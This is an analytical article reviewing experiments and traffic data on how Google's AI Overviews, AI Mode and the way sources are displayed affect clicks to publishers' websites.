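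A publisher could use the country figures to estimate the carousel's effect by comparing clicks from a country where Google had introduced it with clicks from one where it hadn't. News events and seasons would affect both countries to some extent, so a rise in only the first would be better evidence than a before-and-after comparison in one country. But the publisher would need to know which countries got the carousel and when, and Google hasn't named them.

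Google could get a much clearer answer by showing the new design to a random half of users and the old one to the rest. It would need to count visits to all websites from both ordinary results and AI answers.

Suppose 1,000 searches with the old design produce 20 visits from AI answers and 100 from ordinary results, while 1,000 searches with the new design produce 30 from AI answers and 92 from ordinary results. Google could truthfully announce a 50% increase in clicks from AI answers, even though total visits to websites would have risen less than 2%, from 120 to 122. Google tests link designs before releasing them, so it may already have figures like these for the October changes.

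## Field experiments on AI answers and clicks

When a website's visits from Google fall after AI Overviews arrive, its owner can't tell how much of the fall AI Overviews caused, because some readers may have switched to ChatGPT or lost interest in the subject. Comparing searches that have an AI Overview with searches that don't can't isolate the effect either, because Google chooses which searches get one and may pick questions that would have led to fewer clicks anyway. For this reason, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a paper on Pew Research Center's browsing data, reports associations between AI Overviews and clicks rather than causes.

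Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tried to avoid this problem in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). They compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles, whose readers were starting to see AI Overviews, with traffic to the same articles in other languages, whose readers presumably weren't. According to Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026), they estimated that AI Overviews reduced visits from search by about 5%. But if English speakers also took up chatbots faster than other readers during those months, the estimate would include visits lost to chatbots.

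Random assignment deals with both problems. If a computer randomly decides who sees AI Overviews, the two groups will have about the same share of ChatGPT users and simple questions, and the same news will affect both. Any difference in clicks too large to be due to chance must then come from the AI Overviews.

### An extension that hid AI Overviews

The ideal test would change the results page for millions of people. Google "must have done that internally," Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business told Seufert in the interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. Outside researchers can't change Google's pages, but *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a Chrome extension that changes what the browser displays. Agarwal and Sen posted the paper in April and revised it in June.

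The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. The study's browser extension checked the previous 20 days of browsing to exclude people who rarely searched or who used the computer mostly for paid surveys. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 took part. PPC Land reports that the researchers removed 19 people who rate search results for Google, since their searches would not be typical.

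The extension randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For 374, it hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. For two weeks in January and February 2026, it recorded what each results page contained, what people clicked and how long they stayed on the websites they reached.

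More than 95% of the first two groups said afterwards that they had seen no change or weren't sure. This matters because people who know they are missing something may behave differently. Pages loaded in about two seconds for both groups.

Agarwal and Sen had also published their plan before they had results, which makes it harder to pick out favorable findings later. In the plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), they hoped for about 1,500 participants. They fell well short, but had calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks.

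### What a 39.8% fall means

Google produced an AI Overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the AI Overview made 0.37 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.62 among people for whom the extension hid it. An organic click is a click on any unpaid link to an outside website, including links inside an AI Overview. The share of zero-click searches was 73% with the AI Overview and 54% without it.

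The 39.8% in the revised paper is the fall in clicks from 0.62 without the summaries to 0.37 with them. The extension hid the summaries, which increased clicks by more than 39.8% because that increase is measured from the lower number.

If websites would have received 100 clicks without AI Overviews, a 39.8% fall leaves them with 60.2. To get back to 100, they need another 39.8 clicks, an increase of about 66%. If better links raised clicks on these searches by 40%, websites would still have only about 84 of the original 100.

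The 34.5% increase in zero-click searches is also a relative change. In absolute terms, the share rose by 19 percentage points.

The April draft gives a fuller breakdown, with slightly different figures:

| Per 100 searches | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Google produced an AI Overview** | | |
| Organic clicks | 38 | 61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72 | 54 |
| Clicks on Google's own links | 12 | 10 |
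| Ad clicks | 2 | 2 |
| **Google produced no AI Overview** | | |
| Organic clicks | 63 | 66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50 | 47 |

The last two rows are a check on the method because they cover searches where the extension had no AI Overview to hide. The two groups should have behaved alike on these searches, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. If people in the group without AI Overviews were more inclined to click in general, they would have clicked more on these searches too.

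A simple comparison of ordinary Google users' searches with and without an AI Overview would have been nearly right about clicks. The table shows 63 organic clicks per 100 searches without an AI Overview and 38 with one, a difference of 25, while the effect estimated from the experiment is about 23. The same comparison would have overstated the effect on zero-click searches, at 22 percentage points instead of 18.

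Ad clicks didn't change measurably, but they were so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Most searches had no AI Overview, so the fall in clicks across all searches was smaller. In the April draft, the ordinary group made 0.52 organic clicks per search overall, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by the group without AI Overviews. That gap would grow if Google showed AI Overviews on more searches, even if the effect of each one stayed the same.

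Google says its AI features lead people to search more, but Agarwal and Sen found no clear evidence of this. Over two weeks, people without AI Overviews made about five fewer searches than the ordinary group, which averaged 98. The margin of error is about 17 searches either way, so AI Overviews could still increase searching. Total clicks per person are more informative because they include clicks from any extra searches. On searches for which Google produced an AI Overview, the ordinary group made 16 organic clicks per person over the two weeks, and the group without AI Overviews made between 23 and 24.

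### Clicks on the links inside the summary

On searches that showed an AI Overview, the links inside it supplied about 7% or 8% of organic clicks, or roughly three clicks per 100 searches. AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 25 per 100 searches. If nothing else changed, the links inside them would have to bring in about 28 clicks per 100 searches to make up the loss, nine or ten times as many as they did.

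Radsch (2026), who directs a research center at the Open Markets Institute and was a discussant for the paper at a webinar, concludes in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that such links "won't save publishers." She may be right, but the figure describes the links as they were at the start of 2026. Agarwal and Sen themselves suggest "making source links substantially more prominent" as one possible remedy in an article for ProMarket. Their data show how large an improvement websites would need.

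### Which searches and websites lose most

The effect came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. According to the April draft, those searches led to 32 organic clicks per 100 with the AI Overview and 60 without it. When the AI Overview was further down, the numbers were 68 with it and 69 without it.

Agarwal and Sen describe the first difference as an 88% increase from hiding the AI Overview, which is equivalent to a fall of about 47% from showing it. The 39.8% figure is also expressed as a fall.

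Moving AI Overviews down the page might not solve the problem. Google chose their positions, and it may have put them lower on searches where people were going to click anyway. The high click rate on those searches suggests that they were different to begin with. Researchers would have to vary the position at random to measure its effect.

Websites at the top of the ordinary results lost the most clicks, since those further down had few to lose. The first result got 12 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview above it and 23 without one. The second result got 4 instead of 9.

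PPC Land reports that hiding AI Overviews added 0.26 clicks per search when people were looking for information, which they were doing in 71% of searches. The researchers found no clear effect when people were trying to reach a particular website or buy something, but they had far fewer of these searches to study. These results are consistent with summaries mainly replacing visits made to find a fact.

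The effect was also larger among people over 37 (0.32 clicks per search, against 0.18 for younger people) and among those comfortable with AI tools (0.28 against 0.15).

### Were the lost clicks worth having?

The experiment also allows a test of Liz Reid's argument about "bounce clicks." If most of the 25 missing clicks per 100 searches were bounces, the 62 clicks in the group without AI Overviews would include many more bounces than the 37 in the ordinary group, and the average visit without AI Overviews would look clearly worse.

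The June revision compares how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that there was no measurable difference between the groups on any of the three.

This is good evidence against the claim that the lost clicks were mostly worthless. It is weaker evidence that they were worth as much as the remaining clicks, because time on a page is hard to measure accurately and the researchers didn't track subscriptions, purchases or advertising income.

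The survey results are harder to interpret. After two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. People apparently used the summaries but didn't miss them when they were absent. Agarwal told Seufert this was because people pay attention to whatever is at the top of the page, so they read a summary and stop if there is one, but are just as happy to click a link.

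Radsch's subtitle says that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing," which is more than a survey can establish. Agarwal acknowledged that a summary might save people a few seconds at a time, which they might not remember two weeks later. The survey could detect some effects, though, since people in the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings.

A search that ends without a click can also be a success if the person found what they needed on the results page. Researchers call this good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a way to estimate good abandonment with a model trained on complete search sessions reviewed by people. Such a method might detect small benefits that a survey misses, but Agarwal and Sen didn't use one.

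### AI Mode for every search

People in Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 in the ordinary group. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers counted each AI Mode conversation as one search and included the clicks after every follow-up question.

The researchers treat this result as exploratory because many people left the AI Mode group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one that makes Google show a plain page of links. The people who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, but they still rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the ordinary group did.

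A second team, Wang, Gleason, Bart and colleagues (2026), has since tested both products in a preregistered experiment with 1,100 people who used Google in their everyday browsing. Their August paper, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, compares ordinary Google with a version without AI Overviews or AI Mode and a version with only AI Mode. According to Lazuk's *Examining New Research* (2026), removing the AI features raised the click-through rate to outside websites by 8.8 percentage points, and AI Mode alone lowered it by 18.8 points.

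These figures can't be compared directly with the much larger 39.8%, because Wang and colleagues reported the percentage-point change in the share of searches that led to a click. The closest equivalent in Agarwal and Sen's April draft is the share of all searches with at least one organic click, which was 40% with ordinary Google, 50% without AI Overviews and 30% in AI Mode. If the 8.8 points also cover all searches, the two teams found almost the same effect from removing AI features, at about nine and ten points. Wang and colleagues found nearly twice as large a loss in AI Mode as Agarwal and Sen did. Dropouts or different ways of counting a search could explain some of that gap.

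In Wang and colleagues' experiment, AI Mode reduced clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. People had fewer but longer search sessions, and they didn't make more searches per session. They also trusted the results less and felt less in control. Some complained that it was hard to reach a specific website, a problem Google tried to fix in December by adding a navigational card to AI Mode.

AI Mode also increased the use of rival search engines, such as Bing and DuckDuckGo, by 11.2 percentage points. Some of the clicks that websites lost from Google may have come from these competitors instead, which would make the websites' overall loss slightly smaller.

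Both teams required people to use AI Mode for every search. People who choose AI Mode for a question that suits it may be happier with the answer, and they may click more or less than someone who only wanted their bank's login page.

### AI answers on The Washington Post's own site

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at The Washington Post that had a very different outcome. It included 37,561 readers who used the search box on the newspaper's website in October and early November 2024. The Post randomly chose 10,922 of them to see an AI answer above the usual results, with citations to up to five Post articles. The other 26,639 saw only the usual results, which came from the same archive.

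The share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower with the AI answer. Clicks on the cited articles offset 14 of those points, or two thirds of the loss. On Google, by the same kind of calculation, links inside AI Overviews offset only about a tenth of the clicks lost by ordinary results.

Readers with AI answers also searched 29% more and opened 18% fewer articles per search, so each reader opened about 6% more articles in total (1.29 × 0.82 = 1.06).

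The experiment shows that people will click on the sources of an AI answer in some circumstances. People who search the Post's website have already decided to read the Post, whereas many people who ask Google a question just want the answer. The Post also keeps its readers whichever article they open and however often they search. On Google, an extra search keeps the person on Google, and a click on a cited source may move a visit from one publisher to another. Lee and colleagues warn that more searching on services like AI Overviews may not increase publishers' readership.

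The 18% fall in articles per search is therefore the more relevant number for Google, because neither team of researchers found that AI answers made people search more there. It is less than half of Agarwal and Sen's 39.8%. The Post's prominent list of cited articles may partly explain the difference, but the Post introduced the answer and the list together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

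### Google's response and the designs tested

Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly to either experiment on its search engine. It has disputed other research, including Pew's figures and the Wikipedia study's measure of referrals. Its general position is still the one Reid set out in August 2025, before both experiments, when she wrote that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year."

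Reid's claim could be true even if AI Overviews reduce clicks by as much as Agarwal and Sen found. Reid compared one year with the year before, while the experiment compared people with and without AI Overviews at the same time. A rise in searches for other reasons could have offset the lost clicks.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment on Google was limited to desktop users in the United States who were paid to let researchers record their browsing. Radsch expects the losses to be worse on phones, where most people search. This is plausible because an AI Overview fills more of a small screen, but the experiment didn't test it.

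The main experiment also lasted only two weeks. Afterward, about 60% of participants kept the extension, and the researchers swapped the two main groups, hiding AI Overviews from people who had seen them and showing them to people who hadn't. Clicks again rose when the extension hid the summaries, so the effect doesn't depend on which people were in which group. Habits could still change over a year or two. Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University, the paper's other author, told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past the summaries, which would help publishers, or that Google might move toward something more like AI Mode, which would hurt them.

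The more important limit for judging the October changes is that the experiment tested older designs. Agarwal and Sen stopped collecting data on February 10, 2026, before Google added links in May and October. The marketing blog post *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* argues that the experiment also measured a "kinder version" of AI Overviews than the automatically expanded ones Google introduced on August 28, though expansion also reveals more links.

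None of the three experiments tested the new links. Each compared pages that had AI answers with pages that didn't, or with AI Mode, and none compared two ways of linking from the same answer. When Seufert asked in July whether a better design could keep the benefits of AI search without reducing publishers' traffic, Agarwal mentioned Google's efforts to make links more prominent and said their impact was "not yet known."

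## Experiments on how sources are displayed

Researchers have compared ways of showing links in smaller experiments, most of them with chatbots. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) came closest to testing the idea behind the October changes, because it gave people the same details about each source and varied how easy those details were to see and reach.

The participants were 394 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific and paid $3 each. They had to write at least 50 words on universal health care, stricter regulation of social media to curb misinformation, or the medical use of germline gene editing, which changes DNA that children inherit. To gather information, they had to send at least four messages to a chatbot that searched the web.

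One randomly assigned group saw no sources. The other groups saw small badges in the text that linked to the sources, and a card for each source with its title, website and a short excerpt. In the collapsible list, the cards were hidden behind a "Used Sources" button at the top of the answer. Hover cards appeared when the pointer was over a badge. The footer list put all the cards at the end of the answer, and the aligned sidebar put each card beside the statement it supported.

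People hovered over sources far more often when the cards were always visible, averaging 26.7 times with the footer and 24.0 with the sidebar, compared with 5.2 for hover cards and 3.8 for the collapsible list. But most people never opened a source. The collapsible list, which hid the details until people asked for them, had the most clicks (0.85 per person), and hover cards had the fewest (0.32).

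Some of the hovering was probably accidental, since a pointer moving down the page easily crosses a footer full of cards. Google's February test may have counted hovers as engagement. By that measure, the footer would score seven times as high as the collapsible list, even though the list brought websites more visits.

The hover-card result is also relevant to the link previews that Google added in May to reassure people who hesitate to click. He and Liu suggest that a preview may instead tell people enough that they don't need to click. Both could be right. The cards in the experiment included an excerpt from the page, which might answer a reader's question, whereas Google described previews with details such as the website's name, which can reassure readers but can't answer their question.

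Clicks were also rare in a much smaller study of real products. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini chatbot. All nine systems put references in the text; six also used a sidebar, and five also used a footer. Students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

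### Knowledge, interest and agreement

He and Liu also asked participants before and after the task how much they knew about the subject, how much it interested them and how much they agreed with the proposal. People who saw the footer or sidebar reported learning less than people who saw no sources, unless the chatbot's answers contained many citations.

In the statistical model, the footer starts 1.28 points behind and gains 0.05 points with each citation, so the gap closes at about 26 citations over the whole conversation. The sidebar starts 1.93 points behind and gains 0.08 points per citation, so its gap closes at about 24. Interest in the subject followed a similar pattern with hover cards and the sidebar, but the gap closed at about 40 citations.

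The drawback of prominent displays came when the chatbot showed few sources, whether or not anyone used them. The paper's model used the number of citations shown and adjusted separately for how often people hovered and clicked. The abstract says the benefits emerged with "increasing source usage," which wrongly suggests that prominent sources do harm when people ignore them.

The drawback may also be smaller than it sounds, because participants rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test. Seeing a short list of sources could remind people how little they have read, which would lower their ratings without reducing what they know.

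Only the sidebar layout moved people toward agreeing with the proposal they were writing about, and this effect didn't depend on the number of citations. Most of these people opened no sources, so cards beside the text may make an answer more persuasive even when readers don't check it.

The layouts made little difference to how credible, useful or satisfying people found the answers. Four of the 48 estimates in that part of the analysis were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

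### When participants had to cite their sources

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, ran a second experiment with the same four layouts and three subjects. The 372 participants first watched a video on how to use the sources in their version of the chatbot. They then wrote an essay that had to cite at least four different sources, which they could drag from the chatbot's answer into the text.

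| Average per participant | Collapsible list | Hover cards | Footer list | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers on source cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Hovers on badges in the text | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Times they opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Seconds spent reading sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The collapsible list again led to the most visits and hover cards to the fewest. Visible cards again attracted the most hovering, but people who couldn't see the cards hovered over the badges instead. The sidebar had more than five times as many card hovers as the hover-card layout, but less than twice as many hovers on cards and badges combined.

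The task seems to have mattered at least as much as the layout. People with the collapsible list opened about five times as many sources in the 2026 experiment as in the 2025 one, and people with hover cards opened about four times as many, probably because the 2026 task required them to cite something. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants.

Even then, participants in the hover-card group opened a source only 1.2 times on average, although they had to cite at least four different sources. They must never have visited most of the pages cited in their essays, presumably because they found the excerpt on the card sufficient.

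He and Liu found that the layout had no measurable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how transparent they found it or how confident they felt. People rated the sidebar less useful than the collapsible list when there were few citations, but the gap shrank as the number of citations grew.

The layout did affect the essays, which a language model graded for critical thinking. With few citations, the sidebar group was worse than the collapsible-list group at combining several sources. It did better above an estimated 22 citations, slightly fewer than the 26 or so that the average participant saw. Hover cards helped people judge the strength of each piece of evidence as the number of citations increased. According to He and Liu, hover cards let people check one source and carry on writing, while a sidebar interrupts them but helps them compare sources.

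People who kept chatting after the required four messages cited sources much less with the footer, apparently because the earlier sources were further up the conversation. This drawback matters for links at the end of an answer, but the evidence for it is weaker than the rest because about 60% of participants had stopped by then.

### More links and different labels

Google is adding inline links and making them easier to see. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave 303 people short chatbot answers with no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when hovered over.

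Participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, about 10%. Ding and colleagues counted a hover as a check, so their figures don't show how often participants visited the websites. Those who saw five citations were more likely to check than those who saw one, though they also had more citations to check. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

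For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) collected Google's AI-generated answers in January 2024, shortly before Google launched AI Overviews under that name. They showed nine of these answers to each of 4,927 people and randomly chose who would see clickable links to the sources. The links raised trust by about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Trust stayed about the same when the researchers replaced one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one.

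People shown links made about 0.33 more clicks per page. Even if all the extra clicks were on sources, that is only one extra source click for every three answers, although the participants' task was to judge whether each answer was accurate. The difference shrank over the nine answers, which suggests that some early clicks came from curiosity about the format.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answer. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, and one version added a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach." The icons and sentences slightly changed people's first impressions, but the differences disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Participants couldn't click the icons, so the experiment tested sources only as a signal of quality.

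### Links for visits and links for checking

A link in an AI answer can bring a publisher a visit, and it can let a reader check a statement. Google tends to treat these as one benefit in its announcements, but a design can provide either without the other.

Hover cards let readers check a claim without leaving the page. If the traveler whose flight moved by five hours reads that a refund is due, a card with the relevant sentence from the regulator's rules lets them confirm it in seconds, but the source website gets no visit.

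*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach further. When a reader clicks a sentence in an answer about scientific research, the design breaks it into separate claims, each of which opens into excerpts that support or contradict it. The reader can then see the passage highlighted in the original paper in a side panel, without leaving the page. In a test, an outside expert graded claims that 15 graduate and medical students had revised. The average grade was 4.0 after they used this design and 2.9 after they questioned the same papers through a chatbot.

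Readers seem to want excerpts inside the answer. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred them because they made checking less work. One said they might not follow a link when in a rush, since "I would have to do extra work."

Other links bring visits to websites but don't help readers check the answer. A "Dive Deeper" article may be unrelated to the statements in the answer, and a news carousel card offers further reading. In the 2026 experiment, the collapsible list produced the most visits. When there were many citations, however, people with the list were worse at combining sources than people with the sidebar, who had opened far fewer of them.

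In Li and Aral's experiment, links made people trust answers more, although people rarely seem to have followed them and didn't react to the bad ones. A publisher named in an answer can therefore lend it credibility without getting a visit.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. When the answers included clickable sources, people relied less on the wrong answers and more on the right ones. This differs from Li and Aral's result, perhaps because the people in this study had to give their own answers and so had more reason to look at the evidence than Li and Aral's participants, who only rated answers.

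### How closely the tests match Google's designs

| What researchers tested | Nearest Google feature | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Source icons and the "Show all" button, which open a list | Fairly close, but the badges in the experiments also led straight to the source |
| Hover cards | The pop-ups of February 2026 and the link previews of May 2026 | Close on computers, though Google's link previews may show less of the page; no match on phones |
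| Footer list | The source cards Google tested at the bottom of AI Overviews | Fairly close; "Dive Deeper" is a looser match because its articles need not be sources |
| Aligned sidebar | The source cards to the right of an AI Overview on computers | Partial, because the experiments kept each card level with its statement |
| One citation or five | More inline links | Loose, because the citations were only numbers |

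These experiments mostly did not test the October changes. None tested moving the first inline link higher in the text, which Google promised to do, or adding thumbnails, a carousel of recent news or a block of official websites above the answer. The footer results give some reason to expect little from links at the end, but Google's new thumbnails might attract people who would ignore a plain card.

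### Paid tasks and ordinary searches

People in these experiments were paid to work on questions someone else had chosen. That could have made them click more than usual, because an essay needs evidence, or less, because they earned the same if they finished sooner.

The available figures suggest that people click sources more in experiments than in ordinary browsing. In He and Liu's 2025 experiment, people made between 7 and 18 clicks per 100 chatbot answers, depending on the layout. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found that in ordinary browsing, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. The experiments therefore can't predict how many visits websites will get from a Google design. They are more useful for comparing designs, but even the ranking of designs could change for people who want a quick fact and aren't writing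 an essay.

The findings about knowledge are particularly hard to apply to Google's changes. They depend on the number of citations in a conversation of at least four answers, and people using the layouts that put them at a disadvantage caught up only after 24 or more citations. An AI Overview cites about five pages. Probably few participants saw so few citations, so the model is extrapolating when it predicts that displaying those five prominently would leave readers feeling they had learned less. The findings are a better match for a long conversation in AI Mode.

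The chatbots also had no ordinary search results below the answer, so the experiments couldn't show whether a more visible source card takes clicks from those results.

A change in layout may have little effect on people with settled habits. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people check a chatbot's answers however they liked and recorded the pages they visited. Whether someone checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. A more visible link would probably make the most difference to those who check only some answers.

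## Browsing records and publishers' traffic figures

Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, recorded how people search without an assigned task. In March 2025, 900 US adults let software on their own devices log the web pages they visited. Pew published its first results in July 2025 and described the method more fully in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a paper for a July 2026 conference.

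The polling company Ipsos recruited the panel from a sample of home addresses to make it as representative as possible. Over the month, the panelists visited Google results pages 91,121 times, for 68,879 different searches. AI Overviews appeared for 12,593 of those searches (18%), according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew Research Confirms Google AI Overviews Is Eroding Web Ecosystem*.

Pew then looked at what each person did next:

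| Next action | How Pew identified it | Without an AI Overview | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a cited source | The next address matched one of the first three links cited in the AI Overview | Not applicable | 1% |
| Clicked a search result | The next address matched a link on the first page of results | 15% | 8% |
| Ended the session | The person left the browser for at least five seconds | 16% | 26% |

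In the remaining visits, which made up about two-thirds of all searches, people searched Google again or went to a site that Pew couldn't match to any link on the page. "Ended the session" is a broad category that includes someone who looks at a text message for five seconds and comes back.

The 1% figure applies only to pages with an AI Overview. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes it as 1% of all searches, which would mean more than five times as many clicks.

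### If clicks on cited sources doubled

The first two categories can overlap, because Google often cites a page that also appears in the ordinary results. Pew's paper gives no rule for classifying a click on a link to such a page.

If Pew put each visit in only one category, people clicked through to a website in 9% of visits with an AI Overview (8% through search results and 1% through cited sources) and 15% of visits without one. Doubling the clicks on cited sources, from 1% to 2% of visits, would close about 17% of that six-point gap. If the 8% already includes the 1%, the gap is seven points, and doubling would close about 14% of it. Closing the whole gap would take seven times as many clicks on cited sources in the first case and eight times as many in the second.

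These estimates assume that none of the extra clicks would replace clicks on ordinary search results. They are also sensitive to rounding. The 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so doubling it might close as little as 6% of the gap or as much as a third.

Pew also missed some clicks on cited sources, because it matched only the three links that a desktop page showed before the user pressed "Show all." If someone opened a fourth source, Pew would have counted the visit as a click on a search result or as leaving for another site. The data predate the link redesigns Google has made since December 2025.

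Pew collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after people had seen them, and results change over time, especially for news. If a panelist clicked an article in early March that had dropped off the first page by April, Pew couldn't recognize the click. This may be one reason Pew's 15% click rate is so far below the 50% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment when AI Overviews were hidden.

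Because of the delay, Pew may also have put some searches in the wrong group. According to DMG Media's *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation*, a submission to Britain's competition regulator, the share of tracked search terms with an AI Overview in the United States rose overnight in April 2025 from just over 7.5% to more than 15%. If that happened before Pew collected its pages, many of the searches it labeled as having an AI Overview may not have had one in March. If half of the labeled searches didn't, the real rate of clicks on cited sources would be about 2%, and the drop in clicks on ordinary results would probably be larger than Pew reported.

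After Pew used a regression to adjust for differences between people and between searches, AI Overviews were still associated with fewer clicks, though less strongly for longer searches. In the model, an AI Overview was associated with 48% lower odds of clicking a result for a one-word search, and about 30% lower odds for a ten-word search with a noun and a verb. Longer searches are more likely to produce an AI Overview, so "nearly half" may overstate the difference for many of the searches that get one.

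Google told reporters that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset," according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* notes that Google didn't say what the flaws were or publish numbers of its own. The late collection of pages is a flaw, but it doesn't clearly support Google's argument.

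### Chartbeat's 40% fall

Publishers can see that their traffic has changed, but not what was on the results page. Chartbeat, whose software measures traffic for thousands of websites, found that hundreds of publishers got 40% fewer visits from Google Search in July 2026 than a year earlier. Abu-Fadel reports that the fall was twice as steep as the previous year's. At those rates, a publisher with 100 visits from Google in July 2024 would have had about 80 in July 2025 and 48 in July 2026.

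Earlier Chartbeat figures, from different groups of sites, also show large falls. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that Google Search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports a 34% fall in the year to December 2025.

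Small sites lost a much larger share of their search traffic than large ones. Search Engine Land's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years* reports a 60% fall for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, compared with 22% for those with more than 100,000. Some of that difference could come from how Chartbeat sorted the sites by size. If it used their traffic at the end of the two years, a medium-sized site that had lost most of its readers would count as small.

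Chartbeat's figures reflect every cause of a change in Google traffic, including changes in ranking and in what people want to read about. Some readers have moved to chatbots. Axios reports that page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in 2025 but still made up less than 1% of the total. Those page views are a poor measure of how many readers publishers have lost to ChatGPT, because people who get their answer there may never click a link.

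A general loss of interest in news seems a less likely explanation. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct visits, clicks between pages of the same site and "dark social" (visits from links shared privately) all grew. However, analytics software often counts a visit as direct when it can't tell where the visitor came from, so some of the growth in direct visits may have come from other sources.

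Chartbeat also publishes search's share of all page views, which is easy to confuse with the number of visits. In North America, that share fell from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12% a year later, according to Rijo's *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (2026). Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, warns that a lower share doesn't necessarily mean fewer page views from search, since other traffic could have grown. But Rijo says overall traffic held steady. If that was true in North America, page views from search fell by about 43%, close to the 40% for Google.

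The share of traffic from search can also stay level while visits from Search fall. In 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reported that search supplied 19.03% of traffic to 565 US and UK news sites in July, up from 15.52% in January 2019. That figure included visits from Discover. If visits from Search fall from 10 to 8 while visits from Discover rise from 9 to 11, the total stays at 19, but a publisher that depends on Search has lost a fifth of its Search visits.

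### DMG Media's 89%

DMG Media's figure compares two kinds of results page over the same six weeks, from June 18 to July 27, 2025. It does not measure a fall over time, though it is often described that way. Abu-Fadel, for instance, writes that click-through rates "fell by as much as 89% in 2025."

The Daily Mail's click-through rate was 25.23% when it ranked in the top ten on a UK desktop search with no AI Overview. The rate was 2.79%, or 89% lower, when there was an AI Overview with a visible Daily Mail link. The gap was 87% on phones, and 85% to 87% in the United States.

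The two sets of searches may have been very different. DMG Media says many regular readers type "Daily Mail" into Google as a shortcut to the site. Nearly all of them presumably click, so if the first set includes these searches, its click-through rate is much higher than the Daily Mail would get for an ordinary news question.

Even if AI Overviews caused the whole difference in click rates, DMG Media would have lost far less than 89% of its search traffic. AI Overviews appeared for nearly 14% of the roughly 5,000 UK search terms it tracked. If each term were searched equally often, 1,000 searches would include 860 without an AI Overview, bringing 217 clicks, and 140 with one, bringing 4. The total of 221 clicks is about 12% below the 252 expected without any AI Overviews.

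Carly Steven, who runs search strategy at the Daily Mail, made a similar point at a conference. According to Briefly's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*, she called the drop a "big, scary number" but said it hadn't been catastrophic for traffic, because AI Overviews didn't appear for many of the search terms that matter to the newspaper.

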